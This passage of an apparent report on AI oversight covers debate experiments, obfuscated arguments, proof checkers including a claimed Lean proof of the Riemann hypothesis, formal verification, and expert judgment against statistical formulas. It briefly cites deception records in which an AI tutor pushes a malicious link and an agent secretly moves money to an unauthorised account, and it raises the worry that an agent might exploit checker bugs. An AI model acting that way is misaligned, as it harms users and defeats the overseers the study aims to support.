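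The errors support this reading. Single advisers revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), but judges were still less accurate with them. In 52% of the mistaken judgments with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest adviser, which an opponent with the full story could have quoted. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate also has a benefit beyond search, because a judge can put more trust in a claim that a well-informed opponent has failed to refute. But the judge has to notice when the opponent does refute a claim. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge ended the debate after a single round.

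Hearing both sides may matter more than hearing them argue with each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge was right on hard questions 56.7% of the time after hearing one adviser, 62.0% after hearing a separate adviser for each side, and 65.7% after a debate. On easy questions, it was right 82.5% of the time after a debate and 82.2% after hearing two separate advisers.

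Carro and colleagues removed the hidden text. Their debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between two statements, read one debate, and chose again. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but stayed about the same with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

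This is better evidence about judgment than the hidden stories, but weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The judges started below chance, so guessing at random after the debate would have brought them to 50%. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group, so the final 57.6% is uncertain by about ten points either way and can't be distinguished from guessing. The nine-point lead over the group with one adviser could also be chance. Groups of judges who voted, with more weight on confident votes, did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussing the debate with each other added nothing.

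When weaker language models judged the debates in place of humans, most did not improve, and some got worse. This is a reason to be cautious about using cheap models as judges to save human time.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debate can fail even when both debaters know the right answer. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could only insist that there was a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

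Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this claim into two parts, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one part must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments with that structure, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

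The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones are often long too, and a dishonest opponent can always reply that an honest one must contain a mistake. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that all have to be right, and the judge has time to check five. All five will be right if the argument is honest, but they will also all be right 95% of the time if one of the 100 steps is false. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names obfuscated arguments as the primary way a debate could fail to reach the answer that a full examination would.

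One way out is to make debaters write out everything in advance, so that each possible objection already has an answer. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works, which gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive. Their own protocol instead changes who has to find the flaw:

1. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims.
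2. The other AI, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues there.
4. The two repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins and the argument fails. A reviewer of obscure code can therefore assign low probabilities wherever the code is hard to follow, without having to find the bug, and the author has to supply tests that justify higher ones. True claims also fail if every available argument for them depends on many subclaims being exactly right. An earlier version of the main theorem defined this condition wrongly, and three of the co-authors later corrected it.

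Li and colleagues calculate how much a sturdy argument helps a checker find errors. Suppose the pharmacist would accept a claim if most of the relevant studies support it, and an AI tool lists two-thirds of them as favourable. If the claim is false, at most half of the studies support it, so the tool must have misreported at least a sixth of the total. A checker who picks at random from the studies listed as favourable has at least a one-in-four chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of picking a misreported one. Ten picks find one about 94% of the time. But if the tool lists 50 studies out of 99 as favourable, a single misreport could change the conclusion, and ten picks would find it only 20% of the time. In their proposed protocol, the opponent wins outright by showing that an argument is this fragile.

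When each study needs to be broken down further, the chances at each level multiply. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, a single pass catches the lie one time in 64, and catching it with 95% probability takes about 190 passes. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgments as a black box.

These theorems assume idealised debates, in which the person at the end always answers the small question correctly. The judges who overlooked clear arguments about science fiction stories did not meet that standard.

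### Splitting a question into subtasks

Xu and colleagues, whose routing rule gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, also tested two aids on an unusually wide range of tasks. Their 1,886 questions came from nine sources and included long stories, fact-finding, graduate-level science, reasoning puzzles, and records of AI assistants that might have been deceiving their users. More than 420 people, recruited online for their experience in rating AI output, answered without the aids but could search the web and use other AI tools. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered each question 20 times.

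On the 952 questions used for the main results, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have added almost nine points. The rule missed nearly all of that gain because it relied on confidence, and on the deception records the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

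Xu and colleagues tested their aids on the questions where the model was least confident, and scored 122 of those questions. One aid showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain was on the 46 questions that the model got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 that the model got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, and people still adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time. The gain was smaller when several people answered each question and the majority answer was used, with accuracy of 35.2% without the aid and 38.5% with it.

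The other aid was subtask delegation:

1. The model splits the question into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answers each one and states its confidence.
3. People answer the subtasks on which its confidence is below 80%, and may correct the rest.
4. The model combines everything into a final answer.

The table gives the number of right answers, using majority votes.

| Type of question | Questions | People without the aids | Two suggested answers | Subtasks | Model alone |
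|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Fact-finding | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception by an AI | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Splitting the work into subtasks raised accuracy on long stories by 25 points, but that is four more right answers out of 16. The model was confident about nearly every subtask and passed only 0.5% of them to people, so the final answers were essentially its own. Fact-finding is a better example of people and the model working together, because people handled almost half of the subtasks. A question about who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, for example, splits naturally into two searches. Together, people and the model got more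 questions right than either did alone, though only two more than people.

Splitting the science questions into subtasks made the results worse. Many of these questions require a person to weigh several constraints at once, and on some, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence but still reached the wrong conclusion.

The worst result was on deception. The study's introduction lists the gain there as zero points, but the detailed results show that accuracy fell from nine right answers to none. In one record, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of these subtasks was to check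 whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Splitting a question requires judging what is relevant, and here the overseers had left that judgment to the model.

A person reading the whole conversation can sometimes notice what was missed in the subtasks. In the full set of tutoring records, people caught attempts at social manipulation that the model missed, such as steering a user towards revealing a researcher's email address. The model was better at detecting technical threats such as disguised links. Xu and colleagues suggest showing people the entire conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, which would keep the original question in view.

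### Whether checking is easier than producing

All of these methods depend on an answer being easier to check than to produce, as with a sudoku or the debate that came down to a version number. McAleese and colleagues, citing 2018 work by Jan Leike and others, state that people can typically evaluate an AI's output faster and more easily than they could produce the ideal output themselves. Leike, a leading advocate of this view, also worked on CriticGPT.

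The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that checking work is not generally easier than producing it. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A checker must handle whatever she is given, including work designed to get past her, while the person writing a program can keep to what she understands.

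OpenAI's contractors missed bugs that another contractor had planted, even though they had years of experience and most of an hour, and the programs were short. This is evidence for Wentworth's side. But raters in the same study agreed with each other more about the quality of a critique when they also had a description of the bug, which is evidence for Leike's side. Confirming a flaw that someone has described seems to be much easier than finding it.

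That helps an overseer reject bad work, but to approve a report she needs to know that it has no serious flaw, and a list of confirmed flaws cannot establish that. An empty list is reassuring only if the critic or the opposing debater would have found a flaw if there were one, and obfuscated arguments put that in doubt. Barnes and Christiano add that experts can be justifiably confident of an answer far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. A health economist who has watched dozens of ten-year forecasts succeed or fail may be right to distrust this one without being able to show the pharmacist why. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a program can check every step, but very little of a drug analysis can be written as a formal proof.

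## Proof checkers and tests

For some claims, a computer program can check every step of an argument, even one with millions of steps. But someone first has to write both the claim and the argument in a language precise enough for the program to process.

### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians call this kind of software a proof assistant. The most popular one among them is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). It works roughly as follows:

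1. Someone writes the claim as a formal statement, in which every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof in the same language. It can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that earlier users have proved.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps by a rule of logic. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

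With a proof checker, an overseer can accept a proof that she hasn't read and couldn't follow. She still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what she meant and whether the check's assumptions hold.

The first of these is easy to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a short formal version that looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it, so someone trying to prove it would probably discover the mistake. Trying to prove a statement would not expose a mistake that makes it too easy to prove.

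### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, released with a four-page note and no paper. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 working years.

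The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes about two lines. An earlier version by Gomes and Kontorovich fits on one: if a number s has a real part between 0 and 1, and a close relative of the zeta function is zero at s, then the real part of s is 1/2. A contributor had added a formal statement to mathlib "just for fun", and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described one in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement was public long before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

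Two lines are enough only because Mathlib already defines the zeta function and the complex numbers. A reader has to trust those definitions too, but other mathematicians had used and examined them. Loeffler and Stoll's project also used the same theory to prove an established theorem about primes.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof with four tests from the post on Xena. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They covered five theorems, including a more general form of the hypothesis.

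| What could have been wrong | Who checked it, and how |
|---|---|
| The formal statement does not express the hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement. Rubinstein published the five theorems with an explanation of what they mean. |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 source files. |
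| The code proves some other statement | Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement, which volunteers had copied into a separate file. |
| The proof relies on an extra assumption | Rubinstein listed the axioms behind the theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. |
| The checker accepts a false step | Volunteers ran Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages. |

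The list of axioms matters because Lean lets anyone declare any statement an axiom without proving it. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof.

The last row describes a concern people had in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that powerful AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes, as most of mathematics does, that ordinary set theory is consistent.

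Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI from the company that produced the proof also helped check it. This would be a serious weakness in a debate or a critique, but it matters much less here because the kernels that accepted the proof are ordinary programs, Rubinstein published his scripts, and other people reached the same result on their own machines. On November 25, a team at Anthropic also posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted as a proof of the same five statements.

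None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on 13 intermediate claims that it did not prove outright. The lack of a full explanation is a loss for mathematicians who want to use the ideas, but an overseer who only has to accept or reject the theorem can do so without the guide. The kernels handled throughput and memory, which left people to judge two lines and the definitions behind them.

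Other statements take much more reading to check. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of a large part of algebra, and the company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups on the list. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrongly defined group would probably have made the theorem false.

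A reader can also think a proof covers more than it does. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. The main theorem of one paper was a conjecture open since 1960, but the Lean code proved only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than it did, but someone who saw Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that it proved the main result.

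### Proofs about software

A programmer can also state a claim about a program and prove it. This used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test starts from an entry point, a small program that calls some part of a library. Claude worked on 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It proved that each compiled program would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal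 check. Testing could not cover every input of that size, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them.

A user of one of these libraries could still go wrong in several ways:

- She may run it on a different machine. The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V chips and a simplified model of Linux, while most laptops and phones use other chips. This limit may not last. Eight days later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof that covers a whole Linux program compiled for x86, a much more common design.
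- Her own program may run several tasks in parallel, or call a function that none of the 239 entry points reaches.
- She may have an older version. Claude patched some bugs before completing its proofs, and a proof about the patched code doesn't apply to the copy she installed last year.
- She may assume that a program which never crashes gives the right answers. An image library could swap red and blue in every photograph and still satisfy everything that Claude proved.

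### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

Suppose an overseer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that it works. She writes the requirement herself: no item in the output may be larger than the one after it. The AI returns a program that ignores its input and always outputs an empty list. An empty list meets the requirement because it has no items, so the proof is correct and the proof checker accepts it, even though the program is useless.

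She can add requirements one at a time. This table shows what a bad program could still return for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Requirements so far | An output that meets them |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It also has as many items as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It also contains every number from the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| It also contains each number as often as the input does | 1, 3, 3 |

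Only the last set of requirements forces the right answer. Even then, a clinic might use the program to order patients by urgency on a scale where 10 is the most urgent. The program would then meet the requirements by putting the most urgent patients last.

AI systems make similar mistakes when they write the formal statement themselves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells formal verification, give an example in *The proof is in the spec*. Researchers asked a model to formalize a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the false step becomes provable. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

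An AI's formal description of a program can be wrong too. When researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided that problem by proving claims about the compiled programs themselves.

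Reviewing statements can therefore become the slow part of the work. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a software team reports that preparing definitions and statements for human review was harder than writing the proofs. The team spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until people could read them.

### What ordinary tests add

An ordinary software test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the answer the programmer expects. A test on the list 3, 1, 3 would have exposed the program that returns an empty list. But tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A sorting program that fails on lists of more than 65,535 items would pass any number of tests with short lists.

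Fuzzing tries far more inputs, but it needs a general sign of failure, usually a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break a program's unwritten rules and rarely produce such a sign. An online shop that accepts the same discount code twice, for example, keeps running normally. Random inputs are also a poor test of whether software can withstand an attacker. If 3,000 of them cause no failure, the true failure rate for inputs of that kind is probably below 0.1%, but an attacker will look for the rare inputs that do cause one.

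Tests can also check a specification, which a proof takes as given. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, describes an AI-generated interpreter for part of Python, produced as part of the Anthropic project, with a proof that it followed a formal description of the language. The developers then ran more than 1.7 million generated programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95% of the time, leaving roughly 850 differences, all known edge cases. The proof alone could not have revealed a difference that came from the description.

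If the same AI writes both the program and its tests, a single misunderstanding can make both wrong. The overseer gets better evidence if she chooses a few inputs herself and works out the expected answers before she sees the program's output.

### Which questions a program can check

Most decisions in oversight contain some parts that a program can check and others that it can't.

| The overseer's question | What a program could check | What she still has to decide |
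|---|---|---|
| Is this code good enough to use? | It never crashes, on any input up to a set size | Whether it does what its users need |
| Are the costs in the drug analysis right? | Every price is yearly, and the totals add up | Whether the analysis includes the costs that matter |
| Should this agent make a payment? | The account is on an approved list and the sum is within a limit | Whether the purpose is acceptable |
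| Is this medical advice wise? | The dose is below the maximum, and the cited trials exist | Whether this patient should take the drug |

Each entry in the middle column has a condition that someone can state fully in advance. If the model's software labelled each price as monthly or yearly and refused to mix the two, it would catch the error on page 140 before the pharmacist opened the report. It could also compare the ages in the trial with those in the forecast, if someone had entered both as data. Writing each rule takes judgment, but the health service can then apply it to every later report, so the effort is most worthwhile for questions that recur.

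A program cannot settle by itself whether twelve-week trials support a ten-year prediction. It could confirm that the prediction follows from an assumption, such as that the drug's effect stays constant for ten years. The pharmacist would still have to decide whether to believe that assumption, because no proof from the report's own data can establish it. Nobody can even write down the full condition that advice must meet to be wise, because it depends on what this patient wants and on facts that nobody thought to list.

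An agent's aim raises the same difficulty. In one of the deception records that Xu and colleagues used, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. A rule allowing payments only to approved accounts would have blocked the transfer, whatever the agent was trying to do. But the same rule would let an agent pay an approved supplier for goods the company doesn't need. To catch that, an overseer has to know what the company was trying to buy and why.

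## Judgment and whether it can be supplied

An agent that pays an approved supplier for goods the company doesn't need has broken no written rule. The manager who approves the payment could miss the problem in four ways. She may not think to check how much stock the company has. She may check, see 400 units, and not know whether that is a lot for March. She may not know that the directors want to stop selling the product. Or she may rely on another program that marked the order as normal.

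All four are failures of judgment, but they have different remedies.

| Kind of judgment | The manager's question | The pharmacist's question |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what is relevant | Does the stock level matter here? | Does it matter that the trials lasted only twelve weeks? |
| Interpreting evidence with trained expertise | Is 400 units a lot for March? | Does lower blood pressure at twelve weeks mean fewer strokes over ten years? |
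| Deciding what is wanted | Does the company still want to sell this product? | Should the service favour patients who have no other treatment? |
| Knowing when an aid is wrong | Was the program right to mark the order as normal? | Is the critic right that page 60 is doubtful? |

A warehouse clerk could tell the manager whether 400 units is a lot, but only the directors can say whether they still want to sell the product.

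### Simple rules against trained experts

Psychologists and sociologists have tested trained expertise since the 1920s by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the experts have done badly. This suggests that trained expertise may not be the hardest of the four to replace, although many people would expect it to be.

The early formulas described in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) were crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 men on parole, such as their age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting which men would succeed, but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study,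 college counsellors predicted students' grades using an interview and a thick file on each student. A formula that used only a test score and high school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of expert predictions with those of a statistical formula. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. William Grove later led an analysis of 136 studies, published in full in 2000. Grove's team counted a win only when the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won in 64 studies, experts won in eight, and the other 64 were roughly even.

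The experts usually had all the information the formula used, and more. Their experience and years of training made little or no difference to how well they did against it. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts did better, but the eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) argues that the scoring method largely determines whether a statistical rule or an expert scores higher. Suppose 100 people have identical records and 70 of them will succeed at college. Someone who knows only the records does best by predicting success for all 100, which is right 70% of the time. An expert who predicts failure for 30 of them, based on a hunch unrelated to the outcome, will be right 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

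The same holds for other ways of scoring. Let *q* be the share of such people who succeed, and S(p, y) the score for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average score for the group is then

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The best prediction is the *p* that gives the best average score, and it depends only on *q* and the scoring rule. Facts about an individual can affect it only if they are in the record.

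This argument depends on the expert knowing nothing beyond the record and on past rates continuing. An expert who knows something more could still do better. The case against experts is strong because they usually had extra information and seldom gained from it.

One reason is that people are inconsistent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from the results of a personality test. Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's own diagnoses, then compared the two on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it gave the same evidence the same weight every time. A health service could fit a formula to the pharmacist's past decisions, and the formula might be more accurate than she is without using any knowledge she lacks.

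These formulas still depended on people. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, the formula combined 30 ratings based on patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some of them highly interpretive. It put about 81% of 343 patients in the right one of five outcome groups, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The formula was better at combining the ratings, but people had chosen what to rate, made the observations, and decided what counted as a good outcome.

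Recht also points out that Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable data, and thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Whether a report has a serious error is a question of the first kind. But the health service would need many past reports whose errors it knew to build a formula, and a formula based on last year's AI system might fail on this year's. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

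### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known example of when a person should overrule a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, because he usually does. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will predict that he stays at home, but the formula doesn't take injuries into account.

Meehl accepted that experts might notice such exceptions, but he wanted to know how often they were right when they claimed to have found one, and wrote that "we can check up on him actuarially". Suppose a formula answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and an expert overrules it on ten. If six of those ten are real exceptions, she corrects six errors and introduces four, so the total rises to 92. If only three are, the total falls to 86. She has to be right in more than half of her overrides to improve the total, although only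 a tenth of the formula's answers are wrong. If she picked the ten at random, she would correct one error on average, and the total would fall to 82.

Few experts know how often they are right to overrule an AI. The pharmacist could find out by recording each time she does so and why, and having someone check a sample later. The service would then know whether to trust her when she says a case is different.

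Humans also have less of an advantage in spotting exceptions like the broken leg than they did in 1954. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed health records, so a model could find a broken leg in a doctor's notes even if nobody had made a separate entry for it. It still couldn't find exceptions that nobody wrote down. For example, a pharmacist may have heard from a colleague that patients stop taking a drug because it makes them dizzy, when no trial has reported it.

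### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while much of Klein's work was on experts whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree, but concluded together that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the situation contains reliable cues to what is going on and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them.

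Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. They then built a training programme around these cues, so that what had looked like a personal gift could be taught to new nurses.

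Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. In other settings, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early 20th-century physician often had intuitions about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true.

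Confidence is a poor guide to which of these situations an expert is in, because it often comes from the consistency of the evidence rather than its quality. Skill at one part of a job also doesn't guarantee skill at another. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is the rule in most professions, and mention that auditors who are good at judging unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

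People who oversee AI meet the two conditions better for some kinds of error than for others. A programmer who accepts AI-written code often learns within an hour whether it crashes, and after a few hundred cases she may be good at predicting which code will. If the code has a security hole, she may find out years later or never. Her instinct about crashes therefore deserves some trust, and much more than her instinct about security.

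The pharmacist's position is worse. Suppose she reviews 45 reports a year and wrongly passes four. If one of those mistakes comes to light, she gets one lesson a year about missed errors. She learns nothing about the ten-year stroke forecasts for ten years, and by then many other things will have affected the number of strokes. When the supplier replaces the AI system, the new one may make different mistakes, and some of the cues she has learned may stop working.

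Her experience can also mislead her, as the physician's did. If she sends back a sound report because one paragraph seems wrong, and the AI system rewrites that paragraph as she asked, the revision looks like proof that she was right.

Training can fix a lack of feedback more easily than a lack of cues. If the service planted a known error in one report in five and told her the answer on the Friday, she would get nine lessons a year instead of one. Raters at Google DeepMind became almost seven points more accurate with practice, which suggests that such gains are possible on short factual questions. But practice can't teach someone to recognise errors that have no visible signs. If sound and unsound ten-year forecasts look the same on paper, she needs better evidence about the drug.

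### Prediction and what an outcome is worth

Economists use the word "judgment" more narrowly. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats recent progress in AI as an improvement in prediction, meaning better information about which situation a decision-maker is in. It defines judgment as the work of determining what each action would be worth in each situation. In its model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on the situation.

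For the pharmacist, the safe action is to keep the present drug, with a payoff of 0. The risky action is to approve the new one. These numbers are invented:

| | The drug works as forecast (80%) | The drug does not (20%) | Average payoff of approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure costs only money | +10 | −20 | +4 |
| A failure also closes a clinic | +10 | −60 | −4 |

The forecast is the same in both rows, but approving the drug is the better choice only in the first. She should approve if the chance of success is above 67% (20 ÷ 30) in the first row and above 86% (60 ÷ 70) in the second. Even if an AI system predicted perfectly how well the drug works, she would still have to judge how bad it would be to lose the clinic.

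Better prediction can change how much of this judgment she needs. She would approve the new drug if she knew for certain it would work, and keep the old one if she knew for certain it wouldn't. She would no longer need to know whether a failure meant a loss of 20 or 60, only that it was worse than keeping the old drug.

Real decisions involve many more possible situations. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a million combinations, and nobody can decide in advance what every treatment would be worth in each. Agrawal and colleagues emphasise that this thinking takes effort. They find that prediction and judgment complement each other as long as judgment is not too difficult. In complex settings, how better prediction changes the importance of judgment depends largely on whether it lets people automate the decision.

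An AI system could also try to predict the values. Given 200 past decisions by the health service, it might correctly guess that the service would accept a high price for a drug that helps patients with no alternative, which would save the pharmacist from asking each time. But if the service's board disagrees with the guess, the board decides, because it has the authority to set the priorities and may have changed them. With medical advice, that authority usually belongs to the patient. A tool can ask good questions and point out conflicts in someone's stated priorities, and training can teach a doctor to listen, but the person or body concerned has to decide what they want.

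Meehl's comparisons are also limited because they were scored as if everyone wanted the same outcome. Recht notes that a family doctor or trial judge often considers benefits that such scores leave out, and that a person affected by a decision cares more about its effect on them than about the average effect.

### Physicians with a language model

If an AI system interprets evidence better than a trained expert, giving the expert access to that system should help. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* with 50 American physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six patient descriptions. A randomly chosen half could use OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, as well as ordinary medical reference tools. The graders didn't know which group each physician was in. According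 to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, they scored the diagnoses, the evidence listed for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Median score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary tools | 74% | 565 seconds |
| Physicians with ordinary tools and GPT-4 | 76% | 519 seconds |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | – |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that access to GPT-4 changed physicians' scores by between −4 and +8 points. The difference in time could also be due to chance. Yet GPT-4 alone outscored physicians using ordinary tools by 16 points after adjustment, so a physician who copied a good answer from it would have gained far more than one who consulted it.

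Medical knowledge was probably not the main limit, because GPT-4 could supply most of what the physicians' answers lacked. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have asked it the wrong questions, rejected its good suggestions, or stuck to their first diagnosis, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations. The marking scheme may also explain part of the difference, because it gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. A physician with less than ten minutes per case may leave out points she knows, while GPT-4 can write them all down in seconds.

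*From Tool to Teammate* starts from the physicians' lack of skill at questioning the model. It describes a version of GPT-4 built with standing instructions for working with a clinician on a diagnosis. These instructions make the clinician's phrasing matter less, but the clinician still has to weigh the answers.

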